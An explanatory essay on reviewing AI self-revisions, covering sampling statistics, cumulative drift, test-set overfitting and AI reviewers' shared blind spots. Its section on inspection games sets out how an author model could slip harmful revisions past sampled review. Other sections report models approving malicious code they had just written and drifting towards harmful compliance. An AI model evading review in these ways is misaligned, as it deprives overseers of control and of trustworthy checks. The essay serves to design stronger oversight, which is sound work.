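Inspecting an item costs k₁ and saves k₂ with probability p, so it is worthwhile when p × k₂ is more than k₁. In a stable process, every item has the same p, and the faults found in a sample give no information about the items outside it, so if one item is worth inspecting, they all are.

In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer spends 30 cents testing each circuit. A bad circuit costs $30 to repair once it is inside a set, so the threshold is 1%. The company was testing every circuit, but only 0.015% were bad, so it should have tested none. In another example, checking a department store transaction costs 25 cents and correcting a mistake later costs $500, so the threshold is 0.05%. Because 0.1% of transactions contain mistakes, the store should check every one.

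If five of every 1,000 revisions are harmful, p is 0.5%, and reviewers should read every revision if finding and undoing a missed harmful one would take more than 200 times as long as reading one. At five minutes per reading, that is about 17 hours. Almost any revision that damaged a model's values would take longer than that to find and undo, so by this rule the developer should read all 1,000, which would take about 83 hours. A team would only be sampling if it didn't have that much time, so the calculation gives it a reason to submit fewer revisions.

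The calculation depends on assumptions that mostly fail for model revisions. "Stable" means that the fault rate varies only by chance, and retraining the model that writes the revisions breaks that. Deming's rule also assumes a final test that every product with a faulty part fails and every product with sound parts passes. A television with a faulty part will not switch on, so the maker repairs it before a customer sees it. But a model trained on a harmful revision may pass its tests, and two revisions that are sound separately may conflict. The harm from a missed fault then replaces the repair bill in k₂, and that harm may grow if the model writes its successor's training data. Nobody can put a reliable figure on k₂, and it surely differs between a clumsy phrase and a revision that teaches deception. The rule also requires a supply of replacement items, and this assumption does hold, because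 an AI system can always write another revision.

Even when the rule calls for no inspection, SPC for Excel cautions that a company must still inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable. The quality supervisor Emmanuel Papadakis tested the rule against manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item, but in several of Papadakis's cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

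### Reading the high-stakes revisions first

Missing a problem does much more harm in some revisions than in others, so a developer could apply different rules to different kinds. *Stratified sampling* divides a batch into groups and samples each at its own rate. Dodge, quoted by NIST, argued in 1942 for inspecting important characteristics more, and for inspecting less where the past record is good.

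An earlier edition of the American standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), lets the buyer inspect every unit, instead of only a sample, for "critical" defects, those likely to endanger people or make a ship or missile fail. The buyer may reject the whole batch on finding one. A product specification, *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, requires inspectors to check every item for critical characteristics and only a sample for the rest.

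Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 revisions concern honesty or human oversight, and that these include four of the five harmful ones. If a team has time to read 150 revisions and picks them at random from the whole batch, it has a 56% chance of reading at least one harmful revision and will read 0.75 on average. If it instead reads all 100 high-stakes revisions and a random 50 of the other 900, it is certain to read four harmful ones and has a 6% chance of reading the fifth.

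That gain depends on sorting the revisions accurately. If all five harmful revisions were among the 900 that looked routine, the stratified plan would have only a 25% chance of catching one, less than half that of the simple random sample. Parts inspectors know in advance which dimension of a bolt is critical, but a harmful change to how the training code handles long conversations may look like routine maintenance. The 50 readings from the routine group are therefore partly a check on the sorting, and the team should keep them even when time is short. Legislatures face the same difficulty when they single out some instruments for closer scrutiny.

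Estimating the overall fault rate from a stratified sample requires weighting the results. Each revision read from the 900 represents 18, so four faults in the first group and one in the second give an estimate of 22 harmful revisions rather than five. The method is right on average, but a single fault found in the second group can change the estimate a lot.

### When the author can guess what reviewers will read

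Unlike bolts, an author might respond to inspection, which makes sampling what game theorists call an *inspection game*. In the simplest version, the author chooses where to put a harmful revision and the reviewer chooses where to look, each without knowing the other's choice. The author can exploit any fixed habit. If the reviewer always reads the first 50 revisions, the author can put the harmful one in position 51. If the reviewer switches to the last 50, the author can move it to the middle.

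Reviewers do best to choose items unpredictably. If they pick 50 of 1,000 revisions at random, each revision has the same 5% chance of being checked, wherever it is in the batch, and the author gains nothing by knowing the method. But a single harmful revision still gets through 95% of the time.

A 5% chance of discovery might deter an author with something to lose. Suppose the author gains G if the revision takes effect, loses L if reviewers catch it, and is caught with probability q. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − q) × G exceeds q × L, so q must exceed G ÷ (G + L) to deter it. With q at 5%, the loss must be more than 19 times the gain. Tax inspectors can impose fines that large, but it is much less clear what an AI system would lose. If the only consequence is that reviewers strike out the revision, L is close to zero and sampling does not deter the attempt.

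The problem can arise even if the AI system isn't scheming. Suppose a developer trains the author model on which of its drafts reviewers approved, and reviewers always check the revisions that mention honesty. Drafts that change the model's honesty without using the word will be approved more often, so training will favour them. The result looks like evasion even if the model has no representation of the reviewers.

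Some factory inspection practices that are harmless with bolts become weaknesses when the items are AI self-revisions. The Department of Defense's standard allows inspectors to draw their sample while the producer is still assembling the batch. An author that could tell when the day's sample was complete could put anything it liked into the remainder. Reviewers should therefore fix the batch first, then draw the sample with random numbers that the author cannot see or predict. An author can also exploit rules that relax inspection after a clean record by behaving well for ten batches and then stopping. ISO reduces this risk in its skipping procedure by choosing at random which batches to skip, but concealing the choice does not make up for a low rate of inspection.

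If the team stratifies the batch, reading every high-stakes revision and few of the others, the author model's best way to get a harmful revision past review is to make it look routine. At a minimum, a developer should not let the author model decide which group its revisions go in.

### Using AI labels to stretch a human sample

Random samples are small because people's time is scarce, while an AI reviewer could label every revision in the batch. Nobody should simply trust its labels, but people can measure how far off they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels and still get a valid confidence interval, without assuming anything about the machine's accuracy. The estimate, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out, is

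estimated rate = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label)

The first average covers the large set that only the AI needs to label, and the second covers a small random sample that people label too.

For an ordinary fault such as flattery, each revision in the batch of 1,000 gets the label 1 if it is flattering and 0 if it isn't.

1. The AI reviewer labels all 1,000 and flags 120, so the average AI label is 12%.
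2. People label a random sample of 100 without seeing the AI's answers. They find 10 flattering revisions, where the AI had flagged 13.
3. The team compares the two sets of labels on those 100. The AI flagged four revisions that people thought were fine, and missed one that people thought was flattering.
4. The average difference is (1 − 4) ÷ 100, or −3%. The AI flags too much.
5. The corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

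The human sample alone would have given an estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about four points, because the only remaining uncertainty is how often the AI and the people disagree, and they disagreed on just five revisions. Without the AI, people would have had to label about 180 revisions instead of 100 to get the same precision.

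If the AI's labels are bad, the correction still removes the bias but adds noise. If the AI labelled the batch by tossing a coin, the margin would be nearly double what people could get from their own labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the AI's labels. When those labels are useless, the estimate uses only the human ones.

This method also fails for rare faults. Without that adjustment, AI labels narrow the margin only if the AI disagrees with people less often, roughly, than the fault occurs. If flattery occurs in 10% of revisions, an AI that disagrees with people on 5% narrows the margin. But if five in 1,000 revisions are harmful, an AI that disagrees on only 1% widens it. The people's sample will also probably miss a single harmful revision that the AI missed. If the AI flags 12 of the 1,000 revisions, including four of the five harmful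 ones, people can read all 12. But a random sample of 50 from the other 988 has only a 5% chance of including the fifth.

The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so if people and the AI overlook the same faults, the estimate omits those faults and its confidence interval doesn't account for them. The formula requires a random sample, so a team that labels only the revisions the AI was unsure about learns a good deal about hard cases but cannot use it to correct the estimate for the rest.

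Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate the method on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology, where a true answer exists but is hard to obtain. *PERRY* addresses the related problem of using auxiliary data to evaluate decision-making policies, and notes that its setting differs from theirs. Their method is easy to apply to language models. For example, an AI judge could grade 10,000 of a model's answers and people could grade 300 of them. The human labels are the harder part, because two careful reviewers may never agree on whether an answer was too deferential, while astronomers can agree on what would count as a galaxy's true shape.

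### Knowing the rate and authorising the change

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding what to do with a batch, not for estimating its quality. Prediction-powered inference estimates a rate, but someone else must decide what to do with the batch. Using either method doesn't mean that a person has considered each revision and agreed to it.

A sample is enough for many purposes. Deming's example of an enumerative study is setting a fair price for an inventory, where the buyer cares about the total and errors on individual items roughly cancel out. The same is true for a developer measuring whether its training conversations have become wordier. But revisions to a model's values don't cancel out like that. If one revision teaches the model when it can safely lie, 999 good lessons in honesty may not make up for it.

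Under the 1963 military standard, a buyer who will accept batches with 1% faulty items has not given the supplier "the right to supply knowingly any defective unit of product". The buyer can also reject any faulty unit, even in a batch that has passed. Applied to AI, this would mean that approving a batch never gives final approval to a revision that nobody has read. If someone later finds that the revision is harmful, the developer should have to remove it and deal with any model that has already learned from it, which is far harder than returning a faulty item.

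Suppose the developer traces a model's habit of hiding mistakes to revision 613, which was not in the sample. The approver can explain why she accepted a certain risk for the batch, but not why she accepted revision 613, because she never considered it. She authorised a procedure, which can be a legitimate decision if she had the right to make it and knew the odds. It would help to include those odds in the sign-off by saying that reviewers read 50 of 1,000 revisions, found nothing harmful, and could not rule out 50 harmful ones among the rest.

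## Small approved changes that add up over many rounds

Reviewers can read every revision, judge each one correctly, and still end up with a model they would have rejected as a single revision. Suppose a developer scores each new model out of 100 for honesty and approves it if it scores no more than one point below its predecessor. Some allowance is reasonable, because scores vary by chance and a revision that slightly lowers honesty may improve something else. But if every revision lowers the score by a full point, the model after 30 rounds scores 30 points below the first, even though every approval followed the rule. A large total change made up of small approved revisions is called *cumulative drift*.

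Chance variation makes the drift hard to notice. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions honestly, the score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a one-point fall in a single round looks like noise. A 30-point fall over many rounds would be obvious only to someone who compared the first model with the last.

Mistaken approvals add up too. If a test wrongly passes a harmful revision 5% of the time, the chance that it stops all of 50 harmful proposals is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The developer has a 92% chance of approving at least one, and on average approves two or three. A 5% error rate may be tolerable for a committee that considers two proposals a year, but it is much less tolerable when an AI system can write another proposal in a minute.

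### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators met this problem first. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If researchers compare each new drug only with the last one that passed, each approved drug can be slightly worse than the one before, and the losses can add up. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve machine-learning medical software only in a "locked" form, and manufacturers needed a separate review for each update. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree in advance on the kinds of change and a testing procedure, then release updates without further intervention. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked what that procedure should be. They expected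 more bio-creep than with drugs, because software is quick and easy to change.

Feng and colleagues simulated software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The researchers compared six policies, running each simulation 50 times. The table shows sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar.

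| Policy | Final result when proposals slowly worsen | Final result when proposals rise and fall | Average over time when proposals are large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
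| Test against every approved version, with a limit on the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Test against every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

The first four policies either don't limit errors over time or avoid errors by never changing anything. The fifth keeps the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. It gives each test a share of a fixed error allowance, and that share becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The sixth lets the manufacturer earn extra allowance by proving that a new version is clearly better than the last proven improvement.

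In the first column, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped places each time. The five-point rule allows any one of these updates, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. When proposals were tested against the latest version, about nine updates passed over 200 periods and each measure fell by about seven points. Testing against the original, or against every approved version, kept the loss to about one point.

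Testing against the original did badly in the second column. Proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Because the original was weak, even a version that had lost much of the earlier gain still beat it. This policy approved about 42 updates, good and bad, and finished five points below the policies that also tested against later versions. Testing against a fixed original limits how far quality can fall below the starting point, but doesn't protect later gains.

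The stricter policies cost time. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained its software as data accumulated, and most updates were real improvements. Approving everything let through 38 updates, while the policy that limited the number of bad approvals let through about two. The final versions were within a point of each other, because a large enough improvement eventually passed. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the strict policy and 92.2% with no testing, so patients spent longer with inferior software. The third column of the table shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. (The text of the paper mentions a 4% difference between final versions in that simulation, but its table shows no difference.)

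These guarantees also assume that patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the strict policy approved bad updates and ended up performing well below software that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data follow the same distribution throughout. AI developers can hardly assume that, since people ask new models for new things. Developers also have no agreed measure of a model's values to use in place of sensitivity.

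### Devices approved for resembling earlier devices

The FDA's main route to market for medical devices comes close to testing each new version against the latest one. Under the *510(k)* process, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the *predicate*. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that this means the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The new device can then be a predicate for the next one.

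The resulting chains are long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had only one direct predicate but 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. These counts are too low because 128 ancestors had no record of their own predicates.

The ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, shows that such a chain can end in a recall. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had long since abandoned. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

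According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the FDA has interpreted the terms of equivalence permissively enough to clear significantly altered and even novel devices. A new device can also inherit flaws from its predicate. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. Critics disagree about whether these problems discredit the whole process or only its use for risky and complex devices. A long chain of predicates isn't evidence of harm by itself, and most chains don't end in a failure like the ASR hip's. But that hip's faults came to light because hospitals had counted repeat operations, and nobody keeps a comparable register of how a model's values affect its users.

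### How a test set wears out

Testing every revision against the original helps only if the test still works after hundreds of uses. Developers usually keep back a *holdout*, a set of test questions they don't train on. The first result from a holdout is a fair estimate. But if developers keep the revisions that score well and build on them, later revisions gradually fit those particular questions.

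Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the error can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They used half the records as the holdout. Their simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that happened to correlate with the label in both halves and combined them into a predictor. The predictor was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout but only about half the time on new data.

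They propose revealing as little as possible about the holdout. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and an algorithm compares it with the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst gets the holdout's figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from 100 questions to 10,000 at most doubles it. It also grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the analyst overfits. A developer can therefore check a great many sound revisions on one test set, but every revision that fits the training data by luck uses up some of the budget.

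Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. A team can cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above average, and combining them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random submissions would produce a combined entry that scores about 57%, and 1,600 would produce one that scores about 64%, though neither entry is actually better than a coin toss. In the worst case, the gap between an ordinary leaderboard's scores and true accuracy grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

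Blum and Hardt's fix is to publish a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one. The worst-case error then grows with roughly the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would make the worst-case error ten times as large on an ordinary leaderboard, but only about a quarter larger under this rule.

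Real competitors may do much less damage than this. When Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, they found little overfitting, and their rule produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. But a self-revising AI system can make far more attempts than a team of people, and a developer that trains it on which drafts passed rewards it for learning the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts both ideas to AI agents. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the method divides one error budget among all possible sequences of decisions.

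The simplest protection is to test revisions on some questions that their author never sees. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edited itself overnight and ran small tests on its own changes. One night those tests showed it completing more tasks, but a separate run on reserved tasks did not confirm the gain. The check required one more run on 256 tasks each night, which takes little effort when a computer can tell whether a task is complete. For a model's values, people would have to write new situations and agree on what good answers look like, which again takes reviewers' time.

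### Experiments on models trained on their own output

Drift over many rounds is mathematically possible, and researchers have recently begun to measure whether it happens in language models. The most alarming result comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). In *self-distillation*, a model answers a prompt that has extra text in front of it, and is then trained to answer the same way without that text. The updated model produces the answers for the next step.

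Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful prompts that the models did not initially help with, and one harmless word, "Excellent", as the extra text. Compliance with 440 other harmful requests then rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, two freely available models with 14 billion parameters each. Performance on mathematics and on following instructions did not noticeably decline, so someone checking only those scores would have missed the change.

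An approver who read the first round of training data would have found only safe answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra word slightly changed how likely the models were to begin an answer in a particular way, and that each repetition amplified the change. Having a simulated user praise Qwen3's refusals also raised its compliance, to as much as 64%. The damage was greater in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

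The figures are for a bad case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the most harmful stage of training before a model started producing nonsense. The effect appeared with harmless prompts they selected by calculation, but not with randomly chosen ones. Replacing "Excellent" with "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it much the same. Comparing harmful compliance at each stage with that of the original model would also have exposed the problem long before compliance reached 90%.

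*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports much less drift. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on the previous generation's output. When every generation started again from the original model and learned only from the new text, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew in only 12, and the models that showed more of it usually became less coherent.

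The trait did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues trained each generation to prefer its predecessor's answers and continued from the predecessor instead of starting again. The growth mostly disappeared when they used the same kind of training but started fresh each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also continued from the updated model at every step, which may help explain why the two papers report different results. A developer could therefore reduce drift by retraining from a fixed starting model in each round, though this would mean repeating work. A trait could still pass to the next generation through the data, but it seems not to build up this way.

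Written values can also shift when agents may edit them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different stated values, such as openness or conservation, and some could revise them as they worked. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements were longer and more specific to the task. When agents could revise their values, the spread in scores between the six sets of values was a third of what it was when the values stayed fixed. The values seem to have shifted towards whatever the task rewards, though scores on a programming test are only indirect evidence of this. In the experiment on system prompts, by contrast, Stroganov found that the core values persisted, although the models kept changing their wording.

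### Comparing with a fixed original

If the developer in the opening example compared every model with the first one, the total permitted loss would stay at one point, whether after 30 rounds or 300. Chinese regulators already use a similar rule. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that when a manufacturer retrains medical software on new data, it compares the result with the last registered version. A statistically significant difference in performance counts as a major change and requires a new submission. Minor updates don't change the reference version, so they cannot add up unnoticed. The rule is weaker when the test is small, because a small test will rarely find a statistically significant difference even where a real one exists.

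The usual objection to a fixed original, that it also blocks improvement, is much stronger for values than for medical software. The rule for medical software tests whether the new version is worse, so a better version passes. But if the original model always recommends professional help when a conversation turns emotional, a test of similarity to the original will count correcting that habit as drift. A developer could instead score both models against a written standard, but then somebody has to decide whether a change in the standard is itself an improvement.

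*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a compromise. The reference stays fixed for a period, and the developer can replace it only after a "bridge test" that compares the proposed new reference with the old one on fresh data. The total loss then cannot exceed the allowance for one ordinary update plus the allowances for all the bridge tests, as long as none of the tests is wrong. If each allowance is one point and the developer replaces the reference after rounds 10 and 20, the model could lose at most three points over 30 rounds, rather than 30 points. The two bridge tests would also deserve most of the human approvers' time, because approvers could decide at each one whether a departure from the old values was a correction or a loss, which no score can determine.

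Comparing versions cannot protect a quality that the test leaves out. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this with a simple construction in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. A program can solve all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. Each revision makes it fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another. After ten rounds, its score has risen from zero to ten, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to ten. Every revision passes, and the improvement looks even larger when the last version is compared with the original. The example involves no deception. A model's scores would rise in the same way if it became more honest in short test conversations and less honest in long ones.

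### Budgets and full reviews

Mistaken approvals need a separate limit. One option is to make each successive test stricter, so that the chances of error never add up to more than a fixed total. *SGM* (2025) gives a formula for an unlimited series of self-modifications:

permitted error on test k = total budget ÷ (k × (k + 1))

With a total budget of 5%, the first test may wrongly pass a harmful change 2.5% of the time, the tenth 0.045% and the fiftieth 0.002%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. But because later tests are stricter, they need more evidence. The fiftieth would need about four times as many cases as an ordinary test with a 5% error rate to detect the same improvement as reliably. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which also divides up a shrinking budget, acknowledges that its procedure may refuse changes indefinitely.

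*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tries to avoid this deadlock by limiting the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm, instead of the chance of accepting even one such update. This lets more good updates through. But a 5% limit would allow about 50 harmful updates among 1,000 accepted ones, which is far too many if any of them could teach the model to deceive.

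A developer can also stop for a full review once the model has moved a certain distance from the original or gone through a certain number of rounds. *SAHOO* (2026), which monitors drift over repeated self-improvement, found that most of the gains came in the first few cycles and suggests stopping after five to seven. If that holds more widely, limiting the number of rounds would sacrifice little improvement. It may not hold where each round produces a model that is better at making the next revision.

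Feng and colleagues also conclude that automatic tests cannot control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts analyze the system comprehensively every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a larger budget than the routine one, because it would reveal the lost tasks in their example. Either review is useful only if the developer has kept the original model for comparison and is willing to go back to it.

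A couple of years between full reviews is too long for a developer that completes a round every month. It would go through 24 rounds in that time, and the one-point rule would permit a loss of 24 points. The schedule should therefore depend on the number of rounds or the amount of change, so that full reviews come more often when revision speeds up. But a full review takes far longer than approving a single revision, and the people qualified to do it are probably already reviewing the ordinary revisions.

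## AI reviewers: what experiments show about handing review to machines

Full reviews, bridge tests and random samples all take up the time of the same few people. A developer could reduce their workload with an *AI reviewer*, an AI system that examines revisions and either advises the human approver or decides in their place. Developers already use AI reviewers for code and for finished models, and researchers have measured some of the ways these reviewers fail.

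### Summarising, filtering and approving

An AI reviewer can summarise each revision for a person, filter out those a person needn't see, or approve revisions on its own. Suppose five of 1,000 revisions are harmful. The reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. A person takes five minutes to read a revision and 30 seconds to read a summary.

| The AI reviewer's job | What a person reads | Human time | A harmful revision that the AI misjudges |
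|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | 1,000 summaries | About 8 hours | Reaches a person with a reassuring summary |
| Filters | About 54 flagged revisions | 4.5 hours | Takes effect unread |
| Approves alone | Nothing | None | Takes effect unread |

When the AI summarises revisions, a person still makes every decision, but people tend to accept an automated system's advice even when they have the evidence to reject it. When the AI filters revisions, a person reads the ones it flags, and the AI approves the other 946 by itself. For most of the batch, this is the same as letting the AI approve revisions alone, even though it looks like close human oversight.

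### The case for delegating

AI systems need computing power both to write revisions and to review them. A developer with enough of it to generate twice as many revisions can probably have a machine read them too. Review capacity could then keep pace with the number of revisions, so delegating review to AI might remove the bottleneck that hiring only postpones in Naito's model.

Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. A person can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks of this kind. A weaker or cheaper model might therefore be good enough to review a stronger one. Some faults in a model's values are easy to check for in this way, since noticing that an answer is flattering takes less skill than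 writing a good one. Other faults are harder to spot, such as a habit that emerges only after training on a thousand conversations that each look fine.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated code reviewer, had it read every change, would have stopped about a third of them from reaching users. Engineers and the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs. If people miss 10% of bugs and the AI catches a third of those, the two together miss 6.7%. The result supports adding an AI reviewer to human review but not replacing human review with it, because it doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch the AI would miss. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

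OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues reported that it caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, which is a good argument for having the AI advise a person.

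### When reviewers miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, they miss 10% together and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes,

share of faults that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always fail together.

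Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 language models were on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract that agreement. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. The researchers refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

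Researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unknown. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less useful for checking one another while people depend on them more.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a task closer to review, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two reviewers with that correlation who each miss 10% of faults would both miss 6% of faults, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

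There is a similar formula for panels:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Together, the three frontier models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.21.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report this check for the ten small judges. The frontier models make few mistakes, so a few bad labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

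Other experiments also suggest that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine were right on 290, so as many as 15% of their unanimous verdicts may have been wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

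An approver should therefore be wary when several AI reviewers unanimously pass a revision, because their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

### Models that review their own work

Correlated errors are a problem even when the reviewing model is unrelated to the model that wrote the revision. A developer may also have a model review revisions written by the same model or a closely related one, much as aircraft manufacturers' staff certify their employer's designs.

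Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The preference remained for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake, so shared mistakes could produce this preference without any loyalty to similar models.

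Early studies of whether models favour their own answers confused favouritism with quality, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), because a model that always beats a much weaker rival is right to always prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on the judge seeing a name, and hiding the names would not remove it.

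A reviewer's context can matter more than the label on the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just taken the action. In fresh conversations, 99% of the time, a code change that passed its tests received a higher correctness score than one that failed. This fell to 89% when a model rated its code in the same response in which it wrote it, mainly because the models scored their own bad code more generously.

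In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions if they had just written it themselves. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own disclosure of confidential documents as 0 out of 10, though it rated the same action 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

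That last finding makes one of Anthropic's reassuring figures harder to interpret. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The newer models clearly do better than Haiku 4.5 on this test, but it uses the kind of explicit label that Khullar and colleagues found to matter least.

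A developer can easily reduce this bias by giving each revision to a new session that didn't write it, though the new session would still share any blind spots from training. If a model will review work it has just produced, developers should also test it on such work, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other people's or other models' work made self-review look better than it was.

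### Overseeing a stronger model

In self-revision, the reviewer may also be weaker than the author, because each round is supposed to produce a more capable model and the most trusted reviewer will usually be an older one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one by having models play four games. They call the overseer the "Guard" and the model that tries to defeat it the "Houdini".

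They rated the models on a scale borrowed from chess, called Elo:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

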